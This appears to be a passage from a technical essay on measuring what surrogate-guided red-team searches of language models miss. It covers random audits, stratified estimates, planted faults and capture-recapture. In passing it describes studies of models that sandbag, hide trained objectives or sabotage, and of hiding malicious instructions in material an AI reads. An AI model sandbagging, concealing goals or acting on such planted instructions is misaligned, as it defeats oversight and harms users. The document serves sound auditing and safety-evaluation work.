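2. During the search, log every query and score, along with the surrogate's predicted mean and standard deviation for every input after each refit.
3. After the search, divide the unqueried inputs into groups according to the final surrogate's predicted scores and uncertainty.
4. Decide how many inputs to test from each group, and pick them with a random number generator.
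5. Query the target with these inputs and score the results.
6. Compare the number of failures in each group with the number the surrogate predicted.

A red team that fixes the population to be sampled only after the search could leave out inputs it has reason to worry about. A search that generates new inputs as it runs has no complete list to sample from, so the audit covers only the original pool unless the red team can also sample at random from a fixed generator.

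Saving the predictions takes little storage. Two numbers for each of a million inputs take about 8 megabytes, and saving them at every refit takes about 16 gigabytes for a search like that of Lee and colleagues, with roughly 2,000 refits. The final predictions are enough for the audit, but the earlier ones show when a region dropped out of the search and which queries caused it.

For the comparison in step 6, if failures are scores above 0, a Gaussian process gives each input x a failure probability of Φ(μ(x)/σ(x)). A group's predicted failure rate is the average of these probabilities over its inputs.

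A chatbot can reply differently to the same input, so an audit that samples one reply per input can estimate how often a random input produces a failure, but not how many inputs would produce one if tried many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most probable reply, but 74% at least once when it replied to each request 10,000 times.

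### Why the surrogate must not choose the sample

A random sample represents its group because every input in the group has the same chance of selection. Suppose a red team instead tested the 1,000 skipped inputs with the highest predicted scores and found 50 failures. It would learn that the search had stopped too early in regions that already looked risky, but it would learn nothing about the inputs with the lowest predicted scores.

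The surrogate can still define the groups. If its predictions are bad, the groups will mix failing and harmless inputs, which makes the audit less precise but doesn't bias it.

When a surrogate has more influence, it can bias estimates of a model's average error made from few tests. *Active Testing* (2021) used surrogates to choose test images for a classifier, and the estimated error was clearly too high without a correction for how the images were chosen. Other methods use the surrogate's predictions in place of results for untested inputs, so any misspecification of the surrogate enters the estimate directly (*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, 2026).

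Content moderators sometimes compromise by drawing items at random, with each item's chance of selection depending on a model's score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) keeps the resulting estimates unbiased by weighting each item according to its chance of selection. But if the model gives a whole class of failures almost no chance of selection, the estimate will usually be far too low, as in the importance sampling example for driving agents.

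The reported margin of error can also be misleading. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* notes that earlier work on surrogate-chosen tests offered no way to estimate the error from a single run, and proposes a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the tests already made. The resulting margin of error doesn't account for regions where no tests were made.

### What a clean sample rules out

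Suppose a search has used 20,000 queries on a pool of a million inputs, leaving 980,000 untested. The red team draws 1,000 of these uniformly at random and finds no failures. If a share p of the untested inputs fail, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the number of failing untested inputs is about 2,900.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n operations estimate the 95% upper bound on its probability as 3/n, provided n is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

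The table shows the calculation for different sample sizes. The last column gives the chance that a sample includes at least one member of a class of 200 failing inputs.

| Random samples, none failing | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper bound on failing inputs | Chance of hitting a class of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,700 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,900 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 980 | 46% |
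| 30,000 | 0.01% | 96 | 99.8% |

A bound of 0.3% still allows up to 2,900 failures in the Bloom pool, more than the 2,060 that the standard search of Lee and colleagues found there. A sample of 1,000 would also miss the class of 200 about four times out of five. A 95% chance of hitting it takes about 14,600 samples. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean samples, 1.5 times as many as the whole search used.

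The red team has to choose the sample size in advance, because the 95% confidence level would no longer hold if it could stop when the results looked good or keep sampling until they did. One failure in the 1,000 samples would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.47%, or about 4,600 inputs.

### Extra samples where the surrogate is confident

Simple random sampling is unbiased but can leave a sizable margin of error, as Analysis Group notes in an assessment of YouTube's measure of rule-breaking content. Dividing the population into groups can reduce the margin, depending on how many samples each group receives.

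The standard formula for minimizing the margin of error gives a group of N_h inputs with failure rate p_h a number of samples proportional to

N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h))

The auditor has to choose these numbers before knowing the true failure rates. Using the surrogate's predicted rates instead would recreate the blind spot. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average failure probability of one in a million for 600,000 of the 980,000 inputs, 0.5% for another 300,000, and 5% for the remaining 80,000. With 3,000 samples to divide, the formula assigns only 46 to the first group. If 0.25% of that group actually fail, which is 1,500 inputs, the audit has an 89% chance of finding none of them.

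With 2,400 samples in that group, the chance of finding none falls to about 0.2%. Sampling in proportion to group size would give it about 1,840, so 2,400 is extra by either standard. The extra samples are worthwhile because the search has effectively ruled out this group and so will not correct the surrogate's predictions there.

### Combining the groups and checking the predictions

The next table continues the example with invented results. The red team estimates the number of failures in a group by multiplying the group's size by the share of its samples that failed.

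| Surrogate's prediction | Unqueried inputs | Samples | Predicted failures in the sample | Observed failures in the sample | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, low uncertainty | 600,000 | 2,400 | 0.002 | 6 | 1,500 |
| Harmless, high uncertainty | 300,000 | 400 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 |
| Near or above the failure threshold | 80,000 | 200 | 10 | 8 | 3,200 |
| Total | 980,000 | 3,000 | 12 | 16 | 6,200 |

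The estimated failure rate over all the groups is

P̂ = Σ (N_h/N)(k_h/n_h)

where N is the total number of unqueried inputs, n_h is the number of samples from group h, and k_h is the number of those that failed. Here P̂ is 0.63%, or 6,200 failures, with a standard error of about 1,650. Ignoring the groups and dividing 16 by 3,000 would give about 5,200, which is too low because the audit took extra samples from the group with the lowest failure rate.

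The surrogate predicted about 5,500 failures in total, well within the audit's margin of error. In the confident group, however, it predicted less than one failure, while the audit's estimate is 1,500, with a 95% interval from about 550 to 3,300. If the predictions for that group were right, an audit of this size would find even one failure there only about once in 400 attempts, so finding six is conclusive evidence that they were wrong. A red team that compared only the totals would miss this error and conclude that the surrogate was accurate.

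The other groups' results are consistent with the predictions but are weaker evidence, because two failures in 400 samples would be unsurprising even if the true rate were half or double the predicted 0.5%.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and Maynez, 2024) describes a way to combine predictions with a random sample from each group. A red team using it would start with the surrogate's average prediction for each group and add the average error of those predictions on the group's sample. Accurate predictions make the estimate more precise, but the confidence intervals remain valid however accurate the predictions are. The correction does need some failures in the sample. If a group's sample contains none, the calculation can make the estimate look almost exact, and the 3/n rule is safer.

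Adding up the bounds for several clean groups gives too high a total. If all 3,000 samples had been harmless, the 3/n rule would allow up to 750, 2,250 and 1,200 failures in the three groups, or 4,200 in total. But the groups are very unlikely to all be at their upper limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. A better bound is the largest total that would still leave every sample clean 5% of the time. That is 2,250, with all the failures in the second group, where each sample represents the most inputs.

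### From missed failures to recall

The audit can also be used to estimate the search's recall. If a search found 2,060 failures and missed about 6,200, its recall is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 41%. When failures are rare, the failure rate among skipped inputs is a poor substitute for recall. In this example it is only 0.63%, although the search missed three quarters of the failures. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sampling by groups to estimate the recall of content moderation at lower cost.

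ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cautions that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. A red team should do the same because its scorer makes mistakes. If 42% of the 2,060 failures were false alarms, as in the human check of Lee and colleagues' results, only about 1,200 would be real. Recall would then fall to 16% if people had graded the audit sample, and lower still if the classifier had missed some real failures during the search.

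### Estimating the failures in classes nobody has seen

Even a sample that finds failures may miss whole classes of them. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the probability that the next random sample will belong to a class that has not yet appeared:

U = f₁/n

Here n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once among them.

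Suppose that of the six failures in the confident group, four are replies with dangerous medical advice, one reveals personal data and one is an insult. Two classes appear only once, so U is 2/2,400, or 0.08%. This corresponds to about 500 inputs in failure classes that didn't appear in the audit.

The formula works because if any one of the 2,400 results were removed, its class would still appear among the others unless that result was its only member. This is the case for two of the results, so two in 2,400 would have belonged to a class not seen in the rest. Since the samples are random, the next result should belong to a new class about as often.

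In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied this estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating large numbers of inputs. He cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. With 2,400 samples, that keeps the typical error below about 2 percentage points, which is not much use when the estimate is 0.08%. In practice, the estimate seems to perform close to the best available for any distribution, but a figure based on two results is still rough.

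The method can also help when a test finds no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the chance of seeing anything new is an upper bound on the chance of seeing an error. A red team would have to classify the harmless replies too, for example by topic and style. If 12 kinds of reply appeared only once in 1,000 random samples, the estimated chance of something new would be 1.2%. This is looser than the 0.3% bound from the 3/n rule, and it is an estimate rather than a 95% limit.

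The classes need to be distinct. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* shows that the usual estimate can be too high when classes depend on each other. For example, a single reply that both insults the user and reveals personal data may add two classes to f₁.

### Why the search's own finds give the wrong answer

The formula assumes that a class's chance of appearing stays the same from one sample to the next. This is true of random sampling but not of a search that learns from its results. If a search made 20,000 queries and found 2,060 failures, all of them insults, no class of failure would appear exactly once, so the formula would put the chance of a new class at zero, even if the pool also contained 2,000 prompts that led to dangerous medical advice.

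In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied this problem, which they call adaptive bias, in software tests that use feedback about which parts of a program each input reaches. The feedback makes a given error more likely to appear as the test goes on, so estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues developed new estimators that allow for this rising chance of finding errors, but a surrogate that has ruled out a region lowers the chance of finding errors there.

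Another proposal is to wait until the number of classes seen once equals the number seen twice, since the feedback may have little effect by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this on programs where it is known how much a test can reach. The theorem behind the proposal assumes that all classes are equally likely, which is unrealistic for a chatbot's failures.

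Some evidence suggests that adaptive searches needn't distort the mix of what they find. *FOMO* (Roitblat, 2020) examined a legal search in which a model repeatedly chose the next documents for review. In the one dataset tested, the order the model chose didn't affect the distribution of topics found, and a fairly small set of documents included at least one example of every topic. But these topics came from a statistical analysis of the documents' words, and a rare class of failures that the surrogate specifically predicts to be harmless is a harder case.

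### Forecasting from the worst samples

An audit of a few thousand inputs can't directly show what would happen with a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 replies looks the same as a harmless one in a single test, but its elicitation probability is still informative.

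The method converts each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples and shows that they often follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the share S(ψ) of prompts scoring above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S to 1/n gives the score expected of the worst prompt among n:

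ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10^-6 and the top 0.1% above 10^-4. For simplicity, the table uses a line through just these two points. Along this line, −log p shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts, n | −log p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
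| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. To save computation, most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

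Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller test counted any reply containing a key piece of dangerous information as a failure. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. Measuring this took at least 100 replies per prompt.

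The method assumes the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution, so it would not work on prompts chosen by an adaptive search. It also assumes the sample is large enough to reveal the shape of the tail, which may not be true if a small class of prompts behaves differently from the rest. Suppose 200 of the 980,000 skipped prompts always fail. A random sample of 1,000 would miss them all 82% of the time. In that case, the ten highest scores would come from other prompts, and the line in the table would give the 200th-worst prompt an elicitation probability of about 0.001, when it is actually 1.

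Jones and colleagues note that optimizers can also miss behaviours, either by searching the wrong kind of input or by failing to reach the highest score. They suggest weighing the assumptions of optimization against those of forecasting. Forecasting doesn't rely on a surrogate's predictions, but it does require unseen failures to follow the same trend as the visible ones.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of replies needed to measure the elicitation probabilities. They alter the target's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. On requests for harmful help and on tests of other unwanted behaviour, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's weights.

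They also found that innocent rewording can change the risk enormously. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10^-12 chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about belittling people, but a 0.0015 chance for a reworded version with essentially the same meaning. A low elicitation probability for one prompt is therefore only weak evidence that similar prompts are low-risk.

Forecasts from 30% of the 7,725 reworded prompts accurately predicted the worst risks among the remaining 70%. But each question had 25 versions, so a random split puts versions of nearly every question in both parts. The result shows that the forecasts work for new wordings of familiar questions, but not whether they work for unfamiliar kinds of request.

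### What an audit costs

The audit of 3,000 samples adds 15% to a budget of 20,000 queries. If the red team spent those queries on more searching and kept its 10.3% success rate, it would find about 300 failures, compared with 16 in the example audit. The audit is therefore a poor use of queries for a red team paid by the number of failures it finds. But a developer deciding whether a system is safe to release would probably find it more useful to learn that the surrogate missed about 1,500 failures in a region it had ruled out than to see another 300 failures of familiar kinds.

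The audit can also improve the search. Adding the audit's six unexpected failures to the surrogate's training data raises the predictions for similar inputs, so a second search can look for other failures in the same classes. The red team then needs a fresh random sample to check the new surrogate, because the old sample has become training data. Random queries made during a search can serve as part of an audit if the red team logs them separately and compares each result with the prediction made just before it.

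When failures are very rare, as they were for the humanoid agent tested by Uesato and colleagues, a random audit of the whole population is impractical. A much smaller audit could still reveal that the surrogate is badly wrong about one part of the population. If a surrogate had ruled out a group of starting poses from which the agent fell once in 500 attempts, 1,500 random tests from that group would have a 95% chance of producing at least one fall.

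## Auditing by planted failures and by a second search

A random sample of skipped inputs will usually miss a very small class of failures, and unless people grade the replies, it can't reveal failures that the scorer doesn't flag. Planted failures can test for both problems. Someone who takes no part in the search plants known faults in the target, and the share that the search finds estimates its recall. A red team can also run a second search by a different method and compare what the two find.

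### Planting the faults

Auditors can plant a fault by training the target further so that it misbehaves on a chosen topic. They can also put a small program between the search and the target to substitute a harmful reply whenever the input belongs to a chosen group. The program leaves the target's other replies unchanged, while further training may alter them. In either case, the people running the search must not know what the faults are.

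The faults should vary in size, because the search's random starting queries are far more likely to hit a fault that affects 5,000 inputs than one that affects 50.

The timing of the planting also matters. Suppose a red team finishes a search, plants faults only among inputs the search never queried, and repeats the search with the same random seed. If the target's other replies stay the same, the repeated search will miss every fault, however good its method, just as expected improvement missed the spike in Bull's proof. A fairer test uses a pilot search to find regions the surrogate tends to score low, plants faults there, and then starts the real search from fresh random queries.

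### A recall of 55% that hides a blind spot

Suppose the planter creates 20 faults, half in regions the pilot surrogate ranked high and half in regions it ranked low. The search finds 11 of them.

| Region | Faults planted | Faults found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked high | 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| Dismissed | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Both together | 20 | 11 | 55% | 32% to 77% |

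The search found every planted fault where the surrogate predicted failures and almost none elsewhere. A reader who saw only the pooled recall of 55% could conclude that the search misses about half of the faults everywhere. The pooled figure also depends on where the faults were planted. If 18 were planted where the surrogate predicted failures and 2 elsewhere, a search with the same recall in each region would score about 91%.

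Ten planted faults per region are enough to reveal a large gap but not to measure recall precisely. To show with 95% confidence that recall in a region is above 90%, the search would have to find 29 out of 29 planted faults. This calculation assumes that the faults are independent. Ten harmful replies about the same medicine should count as one fault, because finding one leads the search to the others.

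### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a fault that makes the classifier give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a certain trigger. Four triggers were small patches (such as a smiley emoji), four were visual styles (such as wood grain), and four were everyday objects (such as a fork).

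The researchers tested nine tools that produce images showing what might cause a given wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people identify more than half of the triggers on average, and none worked reliably on the visual styles. People who saw the images from all nine tools did best, but their lead was not statistically significant.

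For a red team, the failure on visual styles matters more than the average, because all nine tools had trouble with the same type of fault. The test was also easier than a real search, because the tools were given the wrong answer to investigate and the correct trigger was always among the options. A follow-up contest, described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), added four trojans with secret triggers, which entrants had to discover using any method. The organizers regard trojan tests as only a basic sanity check.

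### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The training documents described 52 such flaws, and further training taught the model to conceal what it was doing.

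Three of the four teams found the objective. The 95% interval for how often a team would find that one fault is 19% to 99%. The result doesn't show how many other kinds of fault the same teams would miss.

AI agents can repeat a game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A separate red-teaming agent found seven of ten different planted behaviours, which is closer to a measure of recall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 93%. A person still had to review the many conversations the agent flagged.

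*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four models, using a different combination of training methods for each, which gave 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

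Recall depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. All then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. A red team that planted faults in only one way could therefore measure recall twice as high as another team that tested the same search with faults planted differently.

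### False alarms and lost evidence

A search could reach 100% recall by flagging every model as faulty, so a planted-failure test also needs decoys. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The other three were decoys with harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three decoys.

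In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that five models are too few to estimate detection rates.

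A search can also find a failure that its final report omits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations based on some 700 scenarios. Its summary report and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

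The auditor had clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, and its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged it. The auditor lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A red team should therefore record whether the search queried a planted fault, whether the scorer recognized it, and whether it appeared in the final report. The saboteurs were also fairly easy targets, since their training hadn't taught them to hide.

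### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Software testing provides the most direct comparison. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of computing time on programs with planted bugs. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs but none of the 50 or more known natural bugs in the same programs.

In three of the programs, 172 of 204 planted bugs lay at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The planting software could insert a bug only where an example input reached, so it favoured places that were easy to reach. Many planted bugs also appeared only when part of the input matched a fixed number in the program. Giving one fuzzer a list of those numbers raised the number of bugs it found from 15 to 655 out of 861, although such a list would be much less useful against most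 natural bugs.

The tests found no natural bugs, but that exaggerates the difference between natural and planted bugs. Most of the natural bugs were hard to detect without a memory checker that the tests didn't use, and the 17 in one program required different settings. Even so, Bundt and colleagues' analysis of where the bugs lay suggests that the planted ones were much easier to find.

In language models, planted faults can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted behaviours and found that the training left traces in the models' internal activity. A tool that reads this activity may therefore find planted faults more easily than natural ones. Training a model to hide a fault makes the fault harder to find. In the 2025 game, having the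 model continue a text about "the assistant" produced revealing answers 11.4% of the time. In the open replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, the rate was close to zero.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks. One tool, which reads likely words from a model's intermediate layers, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking that the fault appears reliably, that the model keeps its other abilities, and that its ordinary replies resemble the original model's. They also check that the fault does not appear without its trigger.

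A planted fault that the search misses is usually stronger evidence than one it finds. If planted faults tend to be easy to find, missing one is a bad sign, but finding one may show little about whether the search would find natural failures. The exception is a fault deliberately made hard to find. Planted faults also can't represent kinds of failure that the planter didn't think of.

### A second search with different blind spots

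A second search doesn't require anyone to know the faults in advance. *AuditBench* shows how much two methods can differ. In one version of the test, the agent could also read reports from Petri, an auditing program that turns preset scenarios into long conversations with the target. This version did slightly worse overall than ordinary chat (30.9% compared with 35.5%) but was better at finding certain behaviours.

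The table shows two of them. The last two columns are calculated from the success rates, assuming that attempts are independent and that each behaviour is equally easy to find in all four models that have it.

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | With Petri reports | Two chat-only attempts | One attempt of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 | 46% | 74% |
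| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 | 99.6% | 97% |

Replacing the second chat-only attempt with the weaker method gains 28 percentage points for the first behaviour and loses about 2 for the other. A red team that chose its second search by average success rate would miss this gain.

A second search that changes only the random seed or the kernel may still have the same blind spots if it uses the same embedding. People can also do the second search. Attenberg and colleagues, for example, paid people to look for a classifier's confident errors. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated red-teaming model succeeded more often than human red teamers at hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads, but it also notes that people may find kinds of attack that the model doesn't generate.

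Comparing two searches' finds by class shows where one search is weak. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a security company, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for vulnerabilities that the company's code scanner had reported. It found all of them in 10 of 17 classes and none in 4. These figures measure recall only against the scanner's finds, so the scanner scores 100% by definition, and vulnerabilities it missed don't count against either method.

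### Testing where two surrogates disagree

A red team can compare surrogates before running a second search. It fits another surrogate, with a different embedding, to the scores it already has, then queries the target on the untested inputs where the two surrogates' predictions disagree.

The comparison should include uncertainty as well as predicted scores. In the penicillin example, the surrogate predicted a mean score of −0.9 for the dangerous prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Suppose a second embedding is sensitive to the word "not" and gives the two prompts a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.95. With the same prior, the second surrogate also predicts −0.9, but with a standard deviation of 0.34. Comparing only the predicted scores would miss this difference.

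Adding three standard deviations to the mean gives −0.54 for the first surrogate and about 0.1 for the second. Since failures are scores above 0, only the first surrogate rules out a failure. The red team can list all the inputs that exactly one surrogate rules out and test a random selection. The dangerous prompt would be on this list and might be tested, but an input that both surrogates rule out would not be on it.

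### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. For two searches, the estimated number of failure classes is

N̂ = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of classes that the two searches found and m is the number that both found.

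Suppose the first search finds 60 classes and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The first search found 30 of the second search's 50 classes, which suggests that its recall is 60%. If its 60 classes are 60% of the total, there are 100 classes. The two searches found 80 different classes between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

A common correction for small counts is Chapman's formula, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives as

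N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For these numbers it gives 99, with a 95% interval from about 84 to 115. The same paper describes how software engineers have used capture–recapture to estimate how many defects remain after a code or design review. They treat the set of defects each inspector finds as one capture.

The method assumes that finding a class in one search doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. If the target has another 100 classes of failure that both searches miss because they use the same embedding, none of the three counts changes, so the estimate stays at 100 when the true total is 200. The first search's recall is then 30% rather than the estimated 60%. The true total is far outside the 95% interval because the interval accounts for chance but not for a shared blind spot.

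The estimate can be too low even without a complete blind spot. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding each of 60 easy classes and a 10% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. On average, each search finds 60 classes, about 49 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then about 73, but the true total is 120.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the red team steers the second search away from failures the first one found, the overlap shrinks. With 10 classes in common instead of 30, the estimate would be 300. A second search guided by disagreement is therefore useful for finding failures but unsuitable for this formula. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the second search's 50 classes weren't real failures, the correct calculation would be 60 × 40 / 30, or 80.

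### How the estimate fails in practice

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture where the true total was known. It used logs in place of searches to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, including those missing from every log. In the main test, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs (97%). Another 23 planned runs had data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%.

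This success depended on a third source that recorded the final state of the system instead of the agent's messages. With the two message logs alone, the interval contained the truth in only 10 of the 277 runs. By analogy, two searches that use similar surrogates may give a poor estimate even if they run separately.

Theodoro also simulated logs that were 20% more likely to lose the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the truth 19% of the time, compared with about 95% without the extra losses. It was barely wider than before, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from the result. Theodoro lists six conditions for using the method, and an auditor has to check all of them from the design of the system.

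Matching the finds correctly also matters. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the interval contained the true value 95% of the time when each action had an exact identifier, but 40% of the time when the method matched actions by their effects. Failure classes have no such identifiers, so a red team should define its classes in advance and have someone sort the finds from both searches without knowing which search produced each one.

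Planted faults can help test whether the searches are independent. Suppose one search finds 12 of 20 planted faults and the other finds 10. If the searches are independent, they should have about 4 missed faults in common, with only about a 1% chance of 7 or more. If they do have 7 or more in common, the red team should assume that the searches share a blind spot and that the capture–recapture estimate is too low.

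### Which audit detects which error

| Error | Random sample of skipped inputs | Planted failures | Second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate dismisses a large class of failures | Likely to detect it | Detects it if a planted fault is similar | Detects it if the second surrogate differs there |
| The surrogate dismisses a very small class | Unlikely to detect it | Detects it if the planter thought of it | May detect it |
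| The scorer doesn't recognize a failure | Detects it only if people grade the replies | Detects it if a planted fault is similar | Detects it only with a different scorer |
| The pool leaves out a kind of failing input | Cannot detect it | Detects it if the planter thought of it | Detects it only if the search goes beyond the pool |
| The final report omits a failure that the search found | Cannot detect it | Detects it if the omitted failure is a planted one | May detect it when the red team compares the finds |

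Only the random sample gives an upper bound on the number of missed failures without assuming what they look like, and that bound covers only the pool. A red team that can run only one audit should therefore use the random sample. Planted failures are most useful for small classes of failure that would have severe consequences, and a second search is most useful when the red team suspects a problem with its embedding or pool.

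### What a red-team report should disclose

Many of the usual measures describe only the failures that a search found. Wei and colleagues, for example, report how quickly their system found failures, how severe, reproducible and novel the failures were, and how many were false alarms. A reader also needs enough information to judge what the search could have missed:

- how the red team built the pool, how large it is, and which languages, topics and uses it leaves out
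- which embedding, kernel and acquisition function the search used, and whether it re-estimated the kernel's parameters from its own queries
- how many queries it made, how many of them were random, and what share of the pool the final surrogate ruled out
- how many failures it found in each class, with near-duplicates counted separately
- how often people disagreed with the scorer, both on replies it flagged and on replies it passed
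- for the random audit, the size of each group, the number of samples, the predicted and observed failures, and the upper bound
- for planted failures, who planted them and how, how many inputs each affected, the recall in high-ranked and in dismissed regions with an interval for each, and the number of false alarms on decoys
- for a second search, the number of classes each search found, the number in common, and every component that the two searches shared

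If the red team ran none of these audits, it should say so and present its count of confirmed failures as a lower bound.
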